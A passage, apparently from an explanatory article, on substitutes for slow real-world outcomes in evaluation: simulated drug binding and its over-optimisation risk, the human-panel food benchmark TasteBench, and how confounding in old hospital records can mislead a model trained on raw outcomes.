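Some fields have faster substitutes for the real outcome. Drug researchers can estimate by computer how well a molecule will bind to its target before anyone makes it. This brings back the risk of over-optimisation, since a molecule can bind perfectly in a simulation and still be useless as a medicine. Food developers have no comparable substitute, according to *TasteBench*, a food-science benchmark that shares its name with the design test described earlier. They have to pay a panel of people to eat a plant-based burger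 to find out whether it tastes like beef. The benchmark took more than 21,000 human evaluations to produce 935 ranked pairs of foods.

Developers could also avoid the delay if they had access to old files from hospitals, insurers and courts, which show how decisions from 20 years ago turned out. But the files show only what happened after the option someone chose. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the patients who took it will have died at a higher rate than those who didn't, and a model trained on the raw outcomes would learn to avoid the drug.
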